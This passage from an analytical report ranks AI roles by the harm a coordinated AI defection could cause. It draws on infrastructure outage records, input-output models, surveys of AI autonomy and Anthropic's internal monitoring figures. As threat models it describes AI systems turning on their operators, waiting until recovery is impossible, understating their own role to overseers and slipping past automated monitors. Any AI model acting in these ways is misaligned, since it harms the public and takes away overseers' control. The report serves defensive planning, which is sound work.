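Sprintson and Oughton checked their estimates against earlier ones, but the checks are weak. They compared their indirect cost for the Texas blackouts with a $664 million estimate from Bhattacharyya and Hastak, who had also used an inoperability model, so neither figure is an independent measurement. For Ian and Isaias they reused the Texas figure, reasoning that a similar number of customer-hours had been lost. Nobody seems to have directly measured the indirect loss from any of the three events.

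They advise trusting the ranking of sectors and the percentage losses more than the totals, which they treat as upper bounds because the models leave out recovery and changes in behaviour. They also advise comparing only estimates based on the same kind of data.

Their revision gives this advice some support. In the preprint, Sprintson and Oughton (2025) estimated the highest indirect loss from Ian at $14.1 billion. The published figure is about a quarter lower, but the three worst-hit private sectors in Texas stayed in the same order in both models for which they report a ranking.

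The order is less stable across models. For Texas, both rankings put financial and business activities first. The critical-input model ranks education, health and services second and construction third, while the Leontief and Ghosh models rank mining and quarrying second and non-metallic mineral products, such as cement and glass, third. Bhattacharyya and Hastak had attributed the largest share of the Texas loss, 18%, to oil and gas extraction.

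Even the agreement on first place may reflect the sector's size more than its dependence. Financial and business activities lost $51 million in the Leontief and Ghosh results, but this was only 0.0013% of the sector's output. Non-metallic mineral products lost $23 million, or 0.1% of output, which is nearly 80 times the percentage loss. Ranking the top three sectors by percentage reverses their order. Sprintson and Oughton recommend both rankings and percentages, but a defender has to choose between them, because dollar rankings favour large sectors and percentage rankings favour the most exposed ones.

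A ranking may not carry over to another country. Klimek, Poledna and Thurner's *Quantifying economic resilience from input–output susceptibility* (2019) studied 56 sectors in 43 countries from 2000 to 2014 and found that a sector's susceptibility to shocks varied greatly by country and year.

### Ranking suppliers who act together

Analysts can also use input-output tables to rank suppliers by the harm they could do on purpose. Veetil (2026), in *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?*, ranked more than 3,500 foreign sectors by the damage each would do if it stopped selling to India. The oil and gas sectors of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates came first, followed by Australian coal mining and Chinese chemicals. Nearly all the top twenty were in fossil fuels, mining or related industries.

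He then repeated the calculation with every sector in a country stopping sales at once. China ranked first, with about twice the effect of the United Arab Emirates, although no Chinese sector had ranked higher than chemicals in the first calculation. A supplier of many moderately important inputs can matter more than a supplier of one vital input. The same could be true of a company that provides AI systems for many ordinary roles.

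Veetil's model also drops the usual assumption that a shock destroys output. The country that imposes the restriction produces as much as before but sells it elsewhere, so the links between sectors change but their capacity does not. This fits an AI purchasing system that sends a hospital's oxygen to another customer better than one that breaks down. But the model still measures damage through economic activity, and it has no separate entry for the purchasing system because it works with sectors.

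### AI roles in an input-output model

Purchase data are usually an even worse guide to the importance of AI roles than to that of electricity. The water company in the invented town may pay less for its crew dispatcher than for its billing assistant, even though losing the dispatcher would do about ten times as much damage by the earlier estimate. If the company built the dispatcher itself, there may be no purchase to record. An AI system that runs experiments inside an AI laboratory sells nothing, and armed forces don't sell their command decisions, so a method that weights functions by market output is little help in ranking either.

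AI systems that do work people used to do may be better modelled as labour than as a purchased input. *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* calculated how much labour each sector had lost to illness, deaths and stay-at-home orders, then used those losses as the starting inoperabilities in the dynamic inoperability model. The same approach could model an AI outage, but it would need data on how much of each sector's work AI systems do.

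The dynamic model is more promising inside a single company, because a manager can estimate the coefficients by asking what else would stop if each function stopped. If no function depends on another, the model reduces to the crude leverage estimate, with the AI share as the starting inoperability and one divided by the substitution time as the recovery rate.

The crew dispatcher's earlier score of 96 represents 12 lost days of crew work. If the pumps would lose 30% of their function without repair crews, they would lose the equivalent of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 days. At a daily loss of 20, that adds 72 points and raises the dispatcher's score to 168. The added points come from the pumps, which the dispatcher doesn't control. A drill could test the 30% figure, and the company could correct it after every real fault.

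The assumption of fixed proportions causes more trouble when many roles fail at once. In the three-sector example, direct losses of 0.2 in both electricity and communications give a total of 0.44 + 0.36 = 0.80, the sum of the separate totals. The model can't represent failures whose combined damage exceeds that sum, such as the loss of both the pump scheduler and the crew dispatcher. If all three sectors directly lost all their output, the equations would give finance an inoperability of about 2.3, which is impossible because a sector can't lose more than it produces. Capping the figures at 1 would leave all three sectors tied.

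This makes it hard to know whether the estimates are too high or too low. Sprintson and Oughton call the totals upper bounds because companies adapt, while the results of Baqaee and Farhi suggest that linear estimates are too low when a large shock hits an input that is hard to replace. For AI roles, the answer probably depends on whether people can still do the work. A company that has kept its dispatchers will adapt within days, but one that has let them go may be unable to replace the system at any price.

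The inoperability model also simplifies by holding prices fixed. *An Agent-Based Extension to Sector-Wise Input-Output Recovery Models* (Hurt, Thurner and Klimek, 2025) lets sectors respond to a change in demand by adjusting prices as well as quantities. In its model, changes in quantity spread to suppliers and changes in price spread to customers. An AI system that sets prices could therefore harm customers through price changes that the inoperability model leaves out.

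The model also treats every failure as an absence of service. Haimes and colleagues describe the spread of false data between control systems as a separate kind of coupling from economic dependence, and they warn that manipulated readings are hard to detect when they stay within the normal range. They assess that risk with a different model, built for cyberattacks on control networks. If a dispatcher sends every crew out on time but to the wrong faults, the accounts show a normal day's output and its inoperability is zero. Ranking harm that occurs without lost output therefore requires a different measure.

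## Evidence from real infrastructure failures

Records of past infrastructure failures show what stopped and for how long, while network scores and economic models estimate what would stop if a service failed. A Dutch team has gathered thousands of these records from the news, the US Department of Homeland Security has spent years asking operators what they depend on, and investigators have reconstructed several large outages in detail. These failures began with accidents, bad weather or human attackers, and none began with many AI systems turning on their operators, so a defender has to work out which lessons would still apply.

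### Cascades in the news

The Dutch team kept a database of serious disruptions to critical infrastructure around the world and updated it daily from news reports. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) examined the database for patterns in European failures when it held more than 2,375 incidents. The database had grown to over 4,500 incidents by the second analysis, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010).

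Both analyses found that fewer sectors start cascades than many dependency models suggest. News reports also rarely described cascades caused by interdependencies. The findings held after the database nearly doubled in size, so they are unlikely to be specific to the first batch of incidents.

A third paper, *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), also drew on news reports and found that cascades are not rare. The cascades followed a few one-way routes around energy and telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. The same five researchers wrote all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

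Cascades also seem to be shallow. Stergiopoulos and colleagues, summarising statistics from media reports, note that a failure rarely reaches infrastructure four or five steps down a chain. In the 2004 telecommunications failure in Rome, the flooded centre disrupted an airport, a press agency, post offices, banks, the electricity distributor and the telephone networks, all of which depended on it directly. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Critical infrastructure breakdowns* describes a failure at the Dutch telecoms company KPN that also affected businesses that relied on it directly. For six hours on a Saturday, shops couldn't take card payments or receive orders.

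If most real cascades stop after one or two steps, counting a service's direct dependents should rank starting points about as well as a measure that follows long chains. Collapses in which failures pass back and forth between networks, as in the coupled-network simulations, would then be uncommon, at least among failures small enough to happen often.

### What news reports miss

Journalists report failures that readers notice, so a database built from news reports can overstate how often failures cascade. Suppose a country has 100 serious failures in a year, and 10 of them cascade. If newspapers cover all 10 cascades, because trains stop or phones go dead, but only 20 of the other 90 failures, a third of the incidents in the database will be cascades, although the true share is a tenth. This bias may affect the finding that cascades are not rare. It may also inflate the prominence of energy,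 since power cuts are hard to miss, while few reporters would trace a hospital's cancelled operations to a fault at a chemical supplier.

The database probably errs in the opposite direction on two-way dependence, by undercounting it. If a power cut knocks out the phones and the phone outage then delays the repair crews, the newspaper reports the event as a power cut, and the database would show a one-way cascade from power to phones.

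Infrastructure managers report much more mutual dependence than appears in the news. Ana Laugé surveyed managers about how badly a failure in each of 11 sectors would affect the others, and *Reliability of expert estimates of cascading failures in Critical Infrastructure* (Abdelgawad and Gonzalez, 2019) reprints her results for failures lasting more than 24 hours. The average ratings, which run from 0 to 5, were 4.1 for the effect of an energy failure on information and communications technology (ICT) and 4.3 for the effect of an ICT failure on energy.

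Other experts disagreed about the second figure. In June 2014, Norway's civil protection directorate asked 30 sector representatives what would happen if a cyberattack disabled the national telecommunications network for five days. They expected a low impact on energy supply, but thought even minor energy disruptions would make the telecommunications failure considerably worse.

The length of an outage may explain part of the conflict between the managers' estimates and the news reports. The managers were describing the second day of an outage, while the news mostly describes the first few hours. Most reported cascades stop quickly, perhaps before two services that depend on each other can worsen each other's failures. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez put Laugé's survey estimates into a simulation and found that the longer the original disruption lasted, the further the total damage exceeded the direct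 damage. The simulation can't confirm the managers' estimates, because it is built from them. Still, a correlated defection could last for weeks, so the survey seems the better guide to two-way dependence.

The survey results match the news reports on where cascades start. A long failure in energy has an average effect of 4.1 on the ten other sectors, compared with 3.8 for ICT, 2.8 for water, 2.7 for transport, and 0.5 for space and research, which ranks last. An AI laboratory would probably belong to the space and research sector, so this ranking would place an AI system that trains its own successors at the bottom.

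Official records avoid some of the bias in news reports. The public incident data of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, include the sectors, the root cause, the number of users, the duration and the user-hours lost. Analysts can use these figures to rank by harm, which news reports seldom allow. However, an incident can count towards several sectors, and none of these fields shows which sector failed first.

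Reporting rules also change. American utilities must report major power disturbances to the Department of Energy, which extended the requirement to municipal utilities and cooperatives in the 1990s. The number of utilities covered rose from around 50 to around 200, and the number of recorded events jumped with it. Department staff don't know how many events still go unreported.

Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. That may be true of typical cascades, but most of the harm may come from a few unusually large ones. If 99 cascades each affect 10,000 people and one affects 50 million, roughly the number who lost power in North America in August 2003, that one accounts for 98% of everyone affected.

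### Asking the operators

News reports reveal a dependency only after something fails. Since 2009, the Department of Homeland Security has tried to find dependencies in advance through its Regional Resiliency Assessment Program. Breor (2018), in *Assessing Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies*, counted more than 80 completed projects. Each project covers the critical infrastructure of one region and typically takes about a year. Operators take part voluntarily.

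The analysts model a whole system, such as the power grid, to see which areas would lose power if a substation failed, and they visit facilities in those areas to learn what a power cut would do to each one.

At each facility, the analysts go through the supplies it needs, such as electricity, fuel, water, communications and critical materials. They ask how soon, how severely and for how long losing each one would affect the facility, and what backups or emergency procedures exist. The water company in the invented town might give these answers.

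| Supply lost | First effect | Backup | Water supply lost once the backup ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Immediate | Generators with two days' fuel | 90% |
| Telephones | After 4 hours | Radios | 10% |
| Treatment chemicals | After 10 days | None | 100% |

Unlike purchase data, these answers show how much water the town loses without electricity, and when. An analyst could use the figures directly in the inoperability equations or in the growth curves that Stergiopoulos and colleagues use.

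The questions concern utilities and materials, so the table has no row for the AI system that schedules the pumps. A defender could add a row for each AI role and ask who could do the work by hand, when they last did it, and how long the company would take to notice that the system was misbehaving.

Some dependencies would stay hidden even then, because a manager usually knows the company's own suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers. Klaver and Luiijf write in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* that critical digital elements are harder to identify than physical ones, since they sit inside other processes and in stacks of services built on one another. Their example is the power grid's need for precise time signals. They add that new digital services can become critical before governments recognise them.

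The programme's analysts visit only some of the facilities in a region, chosen partly by available time and ease of access, and the department gives the final report only to selected participants. Outside researchers therefore can't easily check whether the dependencies operators described match the ones that later failed.

Breor does publish the general findings. Few organisations understood how their infrastructure connects to everyone else's, and response plans seldom included everybody they should have. The most widespread weakness was relying on energy without enough backup power. This is a third kind of evidence that energy is important, though the questionnaire was about utilities, so it was likely to find problems with them.

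### Five large outages

Investigations of individual outages can trace causes that a news report or a site visit would miss. The table gives approximate figures for five outages.

| Outage | Scale | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | 50 million people | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | About a week for 97% of them |
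| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly all of both mainlands | Less than a day |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Customers of one group of data centres | About 15 hours |

The North American blackout of 2003 was a cascading failure. Early in the afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working. Over the next two hours, several of its high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, and the operators, who had received no alarm, did not reduce the load on the others. Soon after four o'clock, the failure spread from Ohio as far as New York and Ontario in about seven minutes. It shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants, according to the website jzhao.xyz. Like many retellings, that website attributes the blackout to the software bug, but the joint American and Canadian investigation also blamed the company's poor understanding of its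 own system, its overgrown trees and weak support from the regional coordinators.

The alarm software did not control anything. It would not have appeared on a map of power lines, and it would have scored zero if systems were rated by the functions they can command. But if the software had worked, the operators could probably have kept the failure local. An AI system that only monitors a grid may therefore deserve as much attention as one that runs part of it.

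The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread through a process that some of the simulations used to test network rankings leave out. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. Outpost24's *Defending Critical Infrastructure in a Hyperconnected Society* reports the official finding of June 2025 that excessive voltage in the transmission grid set off a chain reaction, and adds that investigators ruled out a targeted cyberattack. As the voltage rose, power plants disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher still. The DC approximation that Hines and colleagues and Verma and colleagues used ignores voltage, so their simulations could not have produced this blackout from any starting failure. A ranking based on them would leave out the equipment that controls voltage.

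The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed the Windows computers that received it. The company said this was an error, not a cyberattack. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters went down at about the same time because of the update, not because one had brought down another.

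CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than its rivals. The airline said its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes.

When many functions fail together, they compete for the same repairers, which changes the leverage estimates for the invented town. Separately, the crew dispatcher, billing assistant and pump scheduler scored 96, 9.5 and 6, a total of 111.5. Suppose one team has to restore all three functions in turn. If it starts with the pumps, which take half a day, and then restores crews and billing, the total loss is about 142. If it follows the leverage ranking and restores crews, then billing, then pumps, the pumps are out for more than 40 days and the loss is about 620. A ranking of which roles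 to guard most closely can therefore be a very bad guide to the order of repair. That order should depend on each function's daily loss relative to the days of work needed to restore it.

The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 shows how long recovery can continue after the original fault is fixed. It began in the northern Virginia data centres of Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power. According to Amazon, the cause was a timing error in the automated system that maintains the internet addresses of a widely used database service. The error left the service with an empty address record, which the automation could not repair. Engineers corrected the record by hand in under three hours, but other Amazon systems that relied on the database had built up a backlog by then, and normal service took about another 12 hours to return. Substitution time for an AI role should likewise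 include the time that dependent functions need to catch up.

The December 2015 attack on Ukrainian power distributors shows the value of manual operation. The distributors sent staff to the substations to switch the power back on by hand, without waiting for the control systems, some of which still weren't working weeks later. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and their staff still knew how to use them. A distributor that lacked either the switches or the trained staff would have had a longer outage, closer to the time it took to repair its computers.

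### How far accident records apply to AI defection

Some of what the records show about how infrastructure failures start should also apply to failures involving AI. A hospital without electricity has the same problem whether the cause is a storm, a bug or an AI system, so AI roles that can interrupt energy or telecommunications belong near the top of a ranking. The records also show that a failure can start with an ordinary, authorised action. In November 2006, German grid operators switched off two power lines over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass safely, and within half an hour 15 million Europeans had no power, according to the American Statistical Association. An AI system with permission to carry out routine switching would be in a similar position to those operators.

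AI roles that span several sectors have almost no outage history to draw on. For example, there are no records of what happens when one purchasing system places bad orders in several sectors at once. A defender who relied on past incidents would rank that role low only because it is new.

The finding that most cascades stop quickly is the least safe to apply to AI. Cascades often stop because people intervene, for instance when operators disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid or engineers reroute traffic. Automatic protection devices also help. If AI systems take over the human role, a correlated defection could disable both the service and the response to its failure. Van Eeten and colleagues' evidence shows how well people and simple automation contained failures up to about 2011, and it gives little reason to expect the same from AI systems acting to prolong a failure.

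Restoration times are more useful, mainly as minimums. Restarting power stations and reconnecting lines in the right order takes much the same work whatever caused the blackout. It took Spain most of a day, with all the companies involved trying to help and electricity arriving from France and Morocco. If neighbouring grids used the same AI models, that outside help might not come. EE Power's *Preventing a Dangerous Domino Effect in Europe's Power Grid* describes a study of European blackouts, which estimated that fixing faults within 13 hours could reduce the associated loss of power by 52%.

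Restoration times measured after accidents often end when people repair and restart the failed system, but substitution time excludes that kind of recovery. Records of a return to manual work, like Ukraine's, therefore match substitution time better than records of a repair.

The frequencies of past infrastructure failures do not carry over to AI defection. A count of past storms helps to predict future ones because next year's weather will probably resemble last year's. For events that have never happened, statisticians sometimes use the rule of three, which says that if there have been no events in *n* years, the yearly rate is probably below 3/*n*. Twenty years without a correlated defection would put the rate below 0.15 a year, but the rule assumes that the risk was the same every year. AI systems held few important roles for most of that time, so those years provide almost no evidence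 about future risk.

The timing would also differ. Accidents happen whether or not defenders are ready, although storms and heatwaves do cause several at once. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems defect only once people can no longer recover. The record would look reassuring until then, so any estimate of the likelihood of such a defection has to come from studying the AI systems themselves.

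## Evidence on the roles AI systems hold

Records of past failures show what happens to a town without electricity, but not whether an AI system is now in a position to cut the supply. A defender also needs to know which functions AI systems perform today and how much authority they have. British financial regulators have asked firms about this, one AI laboratory has published figures on its own research, and academics have mapped which companies supply AI to one another. These sources measure different things, and most contain little information about authority.

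### Advice, approval and acting alone

An AI system can advise a person who then does the work, act once a person has approved, or act alone. In the invented town, the system that schedules pumps could suggest a schedule and leave an operator to set the pumps. It could also set the pumps itself, either after the operator clicks a button to approve the schedule or immediately, in which case the operator may never look at the schedule.

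Substitution time is usually shortest for an adviser, because an operator who still sets the pumps every day can carry on without it.

Approval is the hardest of these to judge from outside because it can be a careful check or a formality. A clerk who approves 1,200 payments in an eight-hour day spends at most 24 seconds on each, on average. If the clerk has rejected only three payments all year, the AI system is close to acting alone, even if the company's procedures require human approval. A company can measure this from its own logs by counting rejections and the time spent on each approval, but surveys rarely collect these figures.

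### Finance

In their third survey of British financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of firms already used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to start within three years. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17% of the firms' individual applications of AI.

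The regulators also asked about autonomy. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that one in 50 use cases was fully autonomous.

| Authority of the AI system | Share of use cases |
|---|---|
| No automated decisions | About 45% |
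| Some automated decisions, but less than semi-autonomous | About 40% |
| Semi-autonomous: decides alone, but refers critical or ambiguous cases to a person | About 13% |
| Fully autonomous | 2% |

The breakdown assumes that the fully autonomous cases fall within the 55%. Under The Stack's wording, they fall outside it, which would move two percentage points from the first row to the second. The categories don't quite match advice, approval and acting alone, because the first row is mostly advice and the second presumably includes a lot of work that a person approves.

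On this evidence, British financial firms were cautious. Few AI systems acted entirely alone, and most were used in functions of low materiality, such as those affecting a limited number of customers. However, the survey counted use cases, and a ranking depends on how much of a function AI systems carry out. For example, a bank might have 50 use cases, of which the only fully autonomous one blocks card payments that look fraudulent. It decides on two million payments a day, while the other 49 draft letters and summarise documents 10,000 times a day in total. The autonomous one is 2% of the bank's use cases but accounts for 99.5% of its AI decisions.

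The survey also shows that firms increasingly rely on outside suppliers, who provided a third of all use cases, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses the 75% figure but notes that it dates from 2024 and that the regulators are updating it. The regulators' 2026 survey also asks about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the results by the end of the year. Answering is voluntary, so firms with something awkward to report may be less likely to take part.

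More recent reports from outside the regulators suggest a large change. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (University of Cambridge CCAF, 2026) describes an industry moving towards increasingly autonomous agents. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of all financial firms, gave the agents autonomy.

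The figures of 58% and 2% could both be right, because one counts firms and the other counts use cases. If every bank had 50 use cases, one of them autonomous, 100% of banks would have an autonomous system but only 2% of use cases would be autonomous. AI agents have probably also spread since 2024, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

Burges Salmon also describes a global survey that found that traditional manual oversight is a poor fit for AI in finance, because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. If so, some of the approval in the British figures may offer less protection than it appears to.

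### Infrastructure operators outside finance

The evidence on operators of infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and hospitals describes how they use AI but seldom how common each use is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject after the 2023 US executive order on AI. Its report notes that operators have used AI for many years to detect malicious activity on their computers. It also lists newer possible uses, which are customer chatbots, summaries of cyber threats, faster software writing, and agents that act on a user's instructions.

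Most of this is office work around the infrastructure, and only the agents would obviously be able to operate equipment. CSET advised operators to be cautious about newer AI in sensitive or mission-critical tasks, which suggests that such uses were still uncommon. AI changes a lot in two years, so a defender should not assume they are still uncommon.

CSET also found that operators' resources differ greatly, even within one sector, and strongly affect who can adopt AI. A sector-wide average may therefore not match any operator. If AI systems schedule 60% of the pumping at each of two water companies and none at eight others of equal size, the average is 12%. A regional defender who plans around 12% will prepare too little at the two companies that use AI and too much at the other eight.

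Participants also described uncertainty about who in a company is responsible for AI risk. One called it a "hot potato" that senior managers toss around. A company with no manager responsible for AI risk is unlikely to have a complete list of what its AI systems do, so infrastructure operators might answer even a well-designed survey with guesses.

AI suppliers also have data on use, but only by their own customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that people worked with Claude to learn, revise or get feedback in just over half of conversations on its public website. Automated use dominates in traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software, as a utility might do with its scheduling system. Automated use here means that the customer hands over a whole task, though someone may still check the result before it takes effect.

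### AI development

American, European and British lists of critical infrastructure have no entry for AI development, yet AI systems now do much of the work in at least one laboratory. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work for August 2026 on a six-level scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI.

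| Level | What the AI system does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finds the problem, then plans, develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved | 0% |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close direction | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Less, or nothing | Under 10% |

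The level 4 share was below 1% in February, or 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Either way, it rose sharply in about half a year. A defender who ranked AI roles in August using February measurements would have been relying on an outdated picture of the laboratory.

Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for measuring the share of R&D work led by AI, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Those risks matter more here than in an ordinary productivity study, because an AI system planning to turn on its operators would have a reason to understate its own role.

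The scale also measures how much work the AI system does, not what it can do without permission. A level 4 system might design and test a training run but still need a person to start it. An assistant at level 3 does a smaller share of the work, but it could have more leverage if it can change every file that the researcher working with it can change.

The oversight figures come closer to measuring authority. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month, over 370 a second on average. People could not approve these one by one, so an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. It blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month.

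Another automated system reviews transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for more automated review and passes about 50 to people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, so people receive roughly one in every one or two million. These agents act after approval, but a program gives that approval. Whether this is safer than letting them act alone depends on how well the monitor works, and a block rate doesn't count what the monitor missed.

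### How much AI contributes to AI research

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined how much difference this work makes. It had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to late October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though that number is also very uncertain.

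These estimates imply that without AI systems the laboratory would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed, so losing them would cut its current pace by about 40%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, putting their own productivity with the best internal model at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

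METR's own estimate may be too high because it rests on benchmarks made of easily checked tasks and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low if automating more tasks speeds up progress again. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave defenders outside the company without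 the information a ranking needs most, which is the list of model training steps that AI systems perform.

### Mapping who supplies AI to whom

Surveys and company reports cover one sector or one firm at a time. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to cover the whole industry by collecting publicly reported ties between organisations. They started with 36 providers of large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each month since November 2022, their program searched Google for each provider's name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". It kept up to 15 results from each general search and up to five from each search of three news sites.

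Cen and colleagues ran a language model twice on each of over 13,000 documents to extract pairs of organisations and label each relationship by type, status and direction. Directed links run from the provider of chips, models, money or other resources to the recipient. They then merged different names for the same organisation, removed people, unclear relationships and relationships that had ended, and dropped any organisation that appeared fewer than three times. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

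Each link stands for one type of relationship, in one direction, in one month, so there are far fewer distinct pairs than links. Microsoft and OpenAI account for at least 134 links, because the documents mention an investment in 48 different months, a partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39.

To test the language model, Cen and colleagues compared 50 random relationships with their sources, checking the article's title, both names, the type and the status. All five were correct in 45 cases. In one case the status was wrong, and in four they couldn't check the source, for example because the page no longer existed.

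One error in 46 checkable cases is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the true error rate could be about one in ten. The check also did not test which party in each relationship was the supplier and which the customer, and it could not detect relationships the search missed.

Those missing relationships are the bigger problem. All 15 organisations with the most links are among the 36 that the search started from. These large companies would probably rank high anyway, but the search looked for them by name every month, while it found a hospital software firm only if an article about one of the 36 mentioned that firm. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that this bias skews all their rankings. They also searched only in English and from San Francisco.

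They offer some evidence that their coverage of model providers is good. They calculated that 27.6 equally active companies would produce the concentration they observed in links about AI models, in a group of 1,204 companies. They reason that a number below 36 indicates both high concentration and fairly good coverage. This is not very convincing, since a search built around 36 companies would tend to produce a few dozen dominant names even if the real industry were less concentrated.

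On the map, American federal agencies and the military appear far downstream, meaning that they receive much more from others than they supply. One of the documents behind the map reports a $500 million Pentagon contract with Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. But a contract doesn't show how much authority any AI system at the Pentagon has. No hospital or water company appears among the highest- and lowest-ranked organisations that Cen and colleagues list.

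### One map, several leaders

Cen and colleagues ranked the organisations by several measures, and the leader depends on which one they used.

| Measure | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Google (1,345) | NVIDIA (1,163) |
| Betweenness | Google (0.163) | NVIDIA (0.120) |
| PageRank | OpenAI (0.051) | NVIDIA (0.044) |
| Organisations reachable in two steps downstream | NVIDIA (1,817) | Google (1,773) |
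| Upstream score, supply links only | TSMC (1.60) | Groq (1.41) |

This disagreement is unsurprising because the measures already disagreed in a network of eleven nodes. It is more useful to ask which of them, if any, approximates the harm an AI supplier could do.

Counting the organisations within two steps does little to separate the leading organisations, although it seems the most promising measure because it follows dependencies downstream. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that AI systems run on, reaches 40% of the whole map in two steps, and the others in the top 15 each reach at least 24%. When Cen and colleagues kept only supply links, Google led with 1,019 organisations, followed by Amazon with 1,018 and NVIDIA with 1,017, so adding two newspaper articles to the data could change the order.

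OpenAI's first place on PageRank also needs careful interpretation, because the links run from provider to recipient. If Cen and colleagues ran the calculation in that direction, OpenAI ranks first partly because so many companies invest in it and supply it. Reversing the links would measure who the industry depends on, and could give a different ranking, as it did in the software study.

The upstream score, SpringRank, treats each link as a spring that pulls the supplier to one step above the customer. In a simple chain where a chip maker supplies a cloud company, which supplies a model developer, which supplies a hospital, the four end up one step apart in that order. In a real network the springs pull against each other, and the scores are a compromise between them. The scores cover only organisations with at least 50 links.

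TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips for many other companies, ranks first. The ranking is a sensible description of the industry, but it is misleading as a ranking of danger if AI systems defect. If TSMC stopped production, existing chips would keep working and the shortage would build up over months, whereas a model developer's customers would be affected the same day its systems stopped working. When Cen and colleagues kept only links about models, TSMC dropped out of the top six. Together AI, which rents out computing power and access to models, ranked first with a score of 0.90, just ahead of Amazon with 0.89.

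Cen and colleagues also looked for organisations that connect otherwise separate clusters by counting each one's neighbours outside its own cluster. OpenAI has the most such neighbours in links about models (213), and NVIDIA has the most in links about computing (165). This measure may be the most useful for finding suppliers whose failure would affect unrelated industries, although the clusters are based on press coverage, not contracts.

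None of these measures describes how much authority an AI system has. The map links IBM to OpenAI because IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger one. That link would look the same whether the clients used the model to draft emails or to approve loans. The map would probably leave out a small water company's suppliers, since few journalists write about the company's software. So a defender could use the map to see which suppliers to ask about, then ask the customers what each system can do.

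### Weighting dependence by AI share

Even rough figures for AI's share of each sector's work can overturn a ranking based on dependence alone. In the three-sector economy from the inoperability model, each unit of direct loss causes a total loss of about 2.21 units if it starts in electricity, 1.82 in communications and 1 in finance. If AI systems stop working, the direct loss in each sector depends on how much of its work they were doing. The AI shares below are invented.

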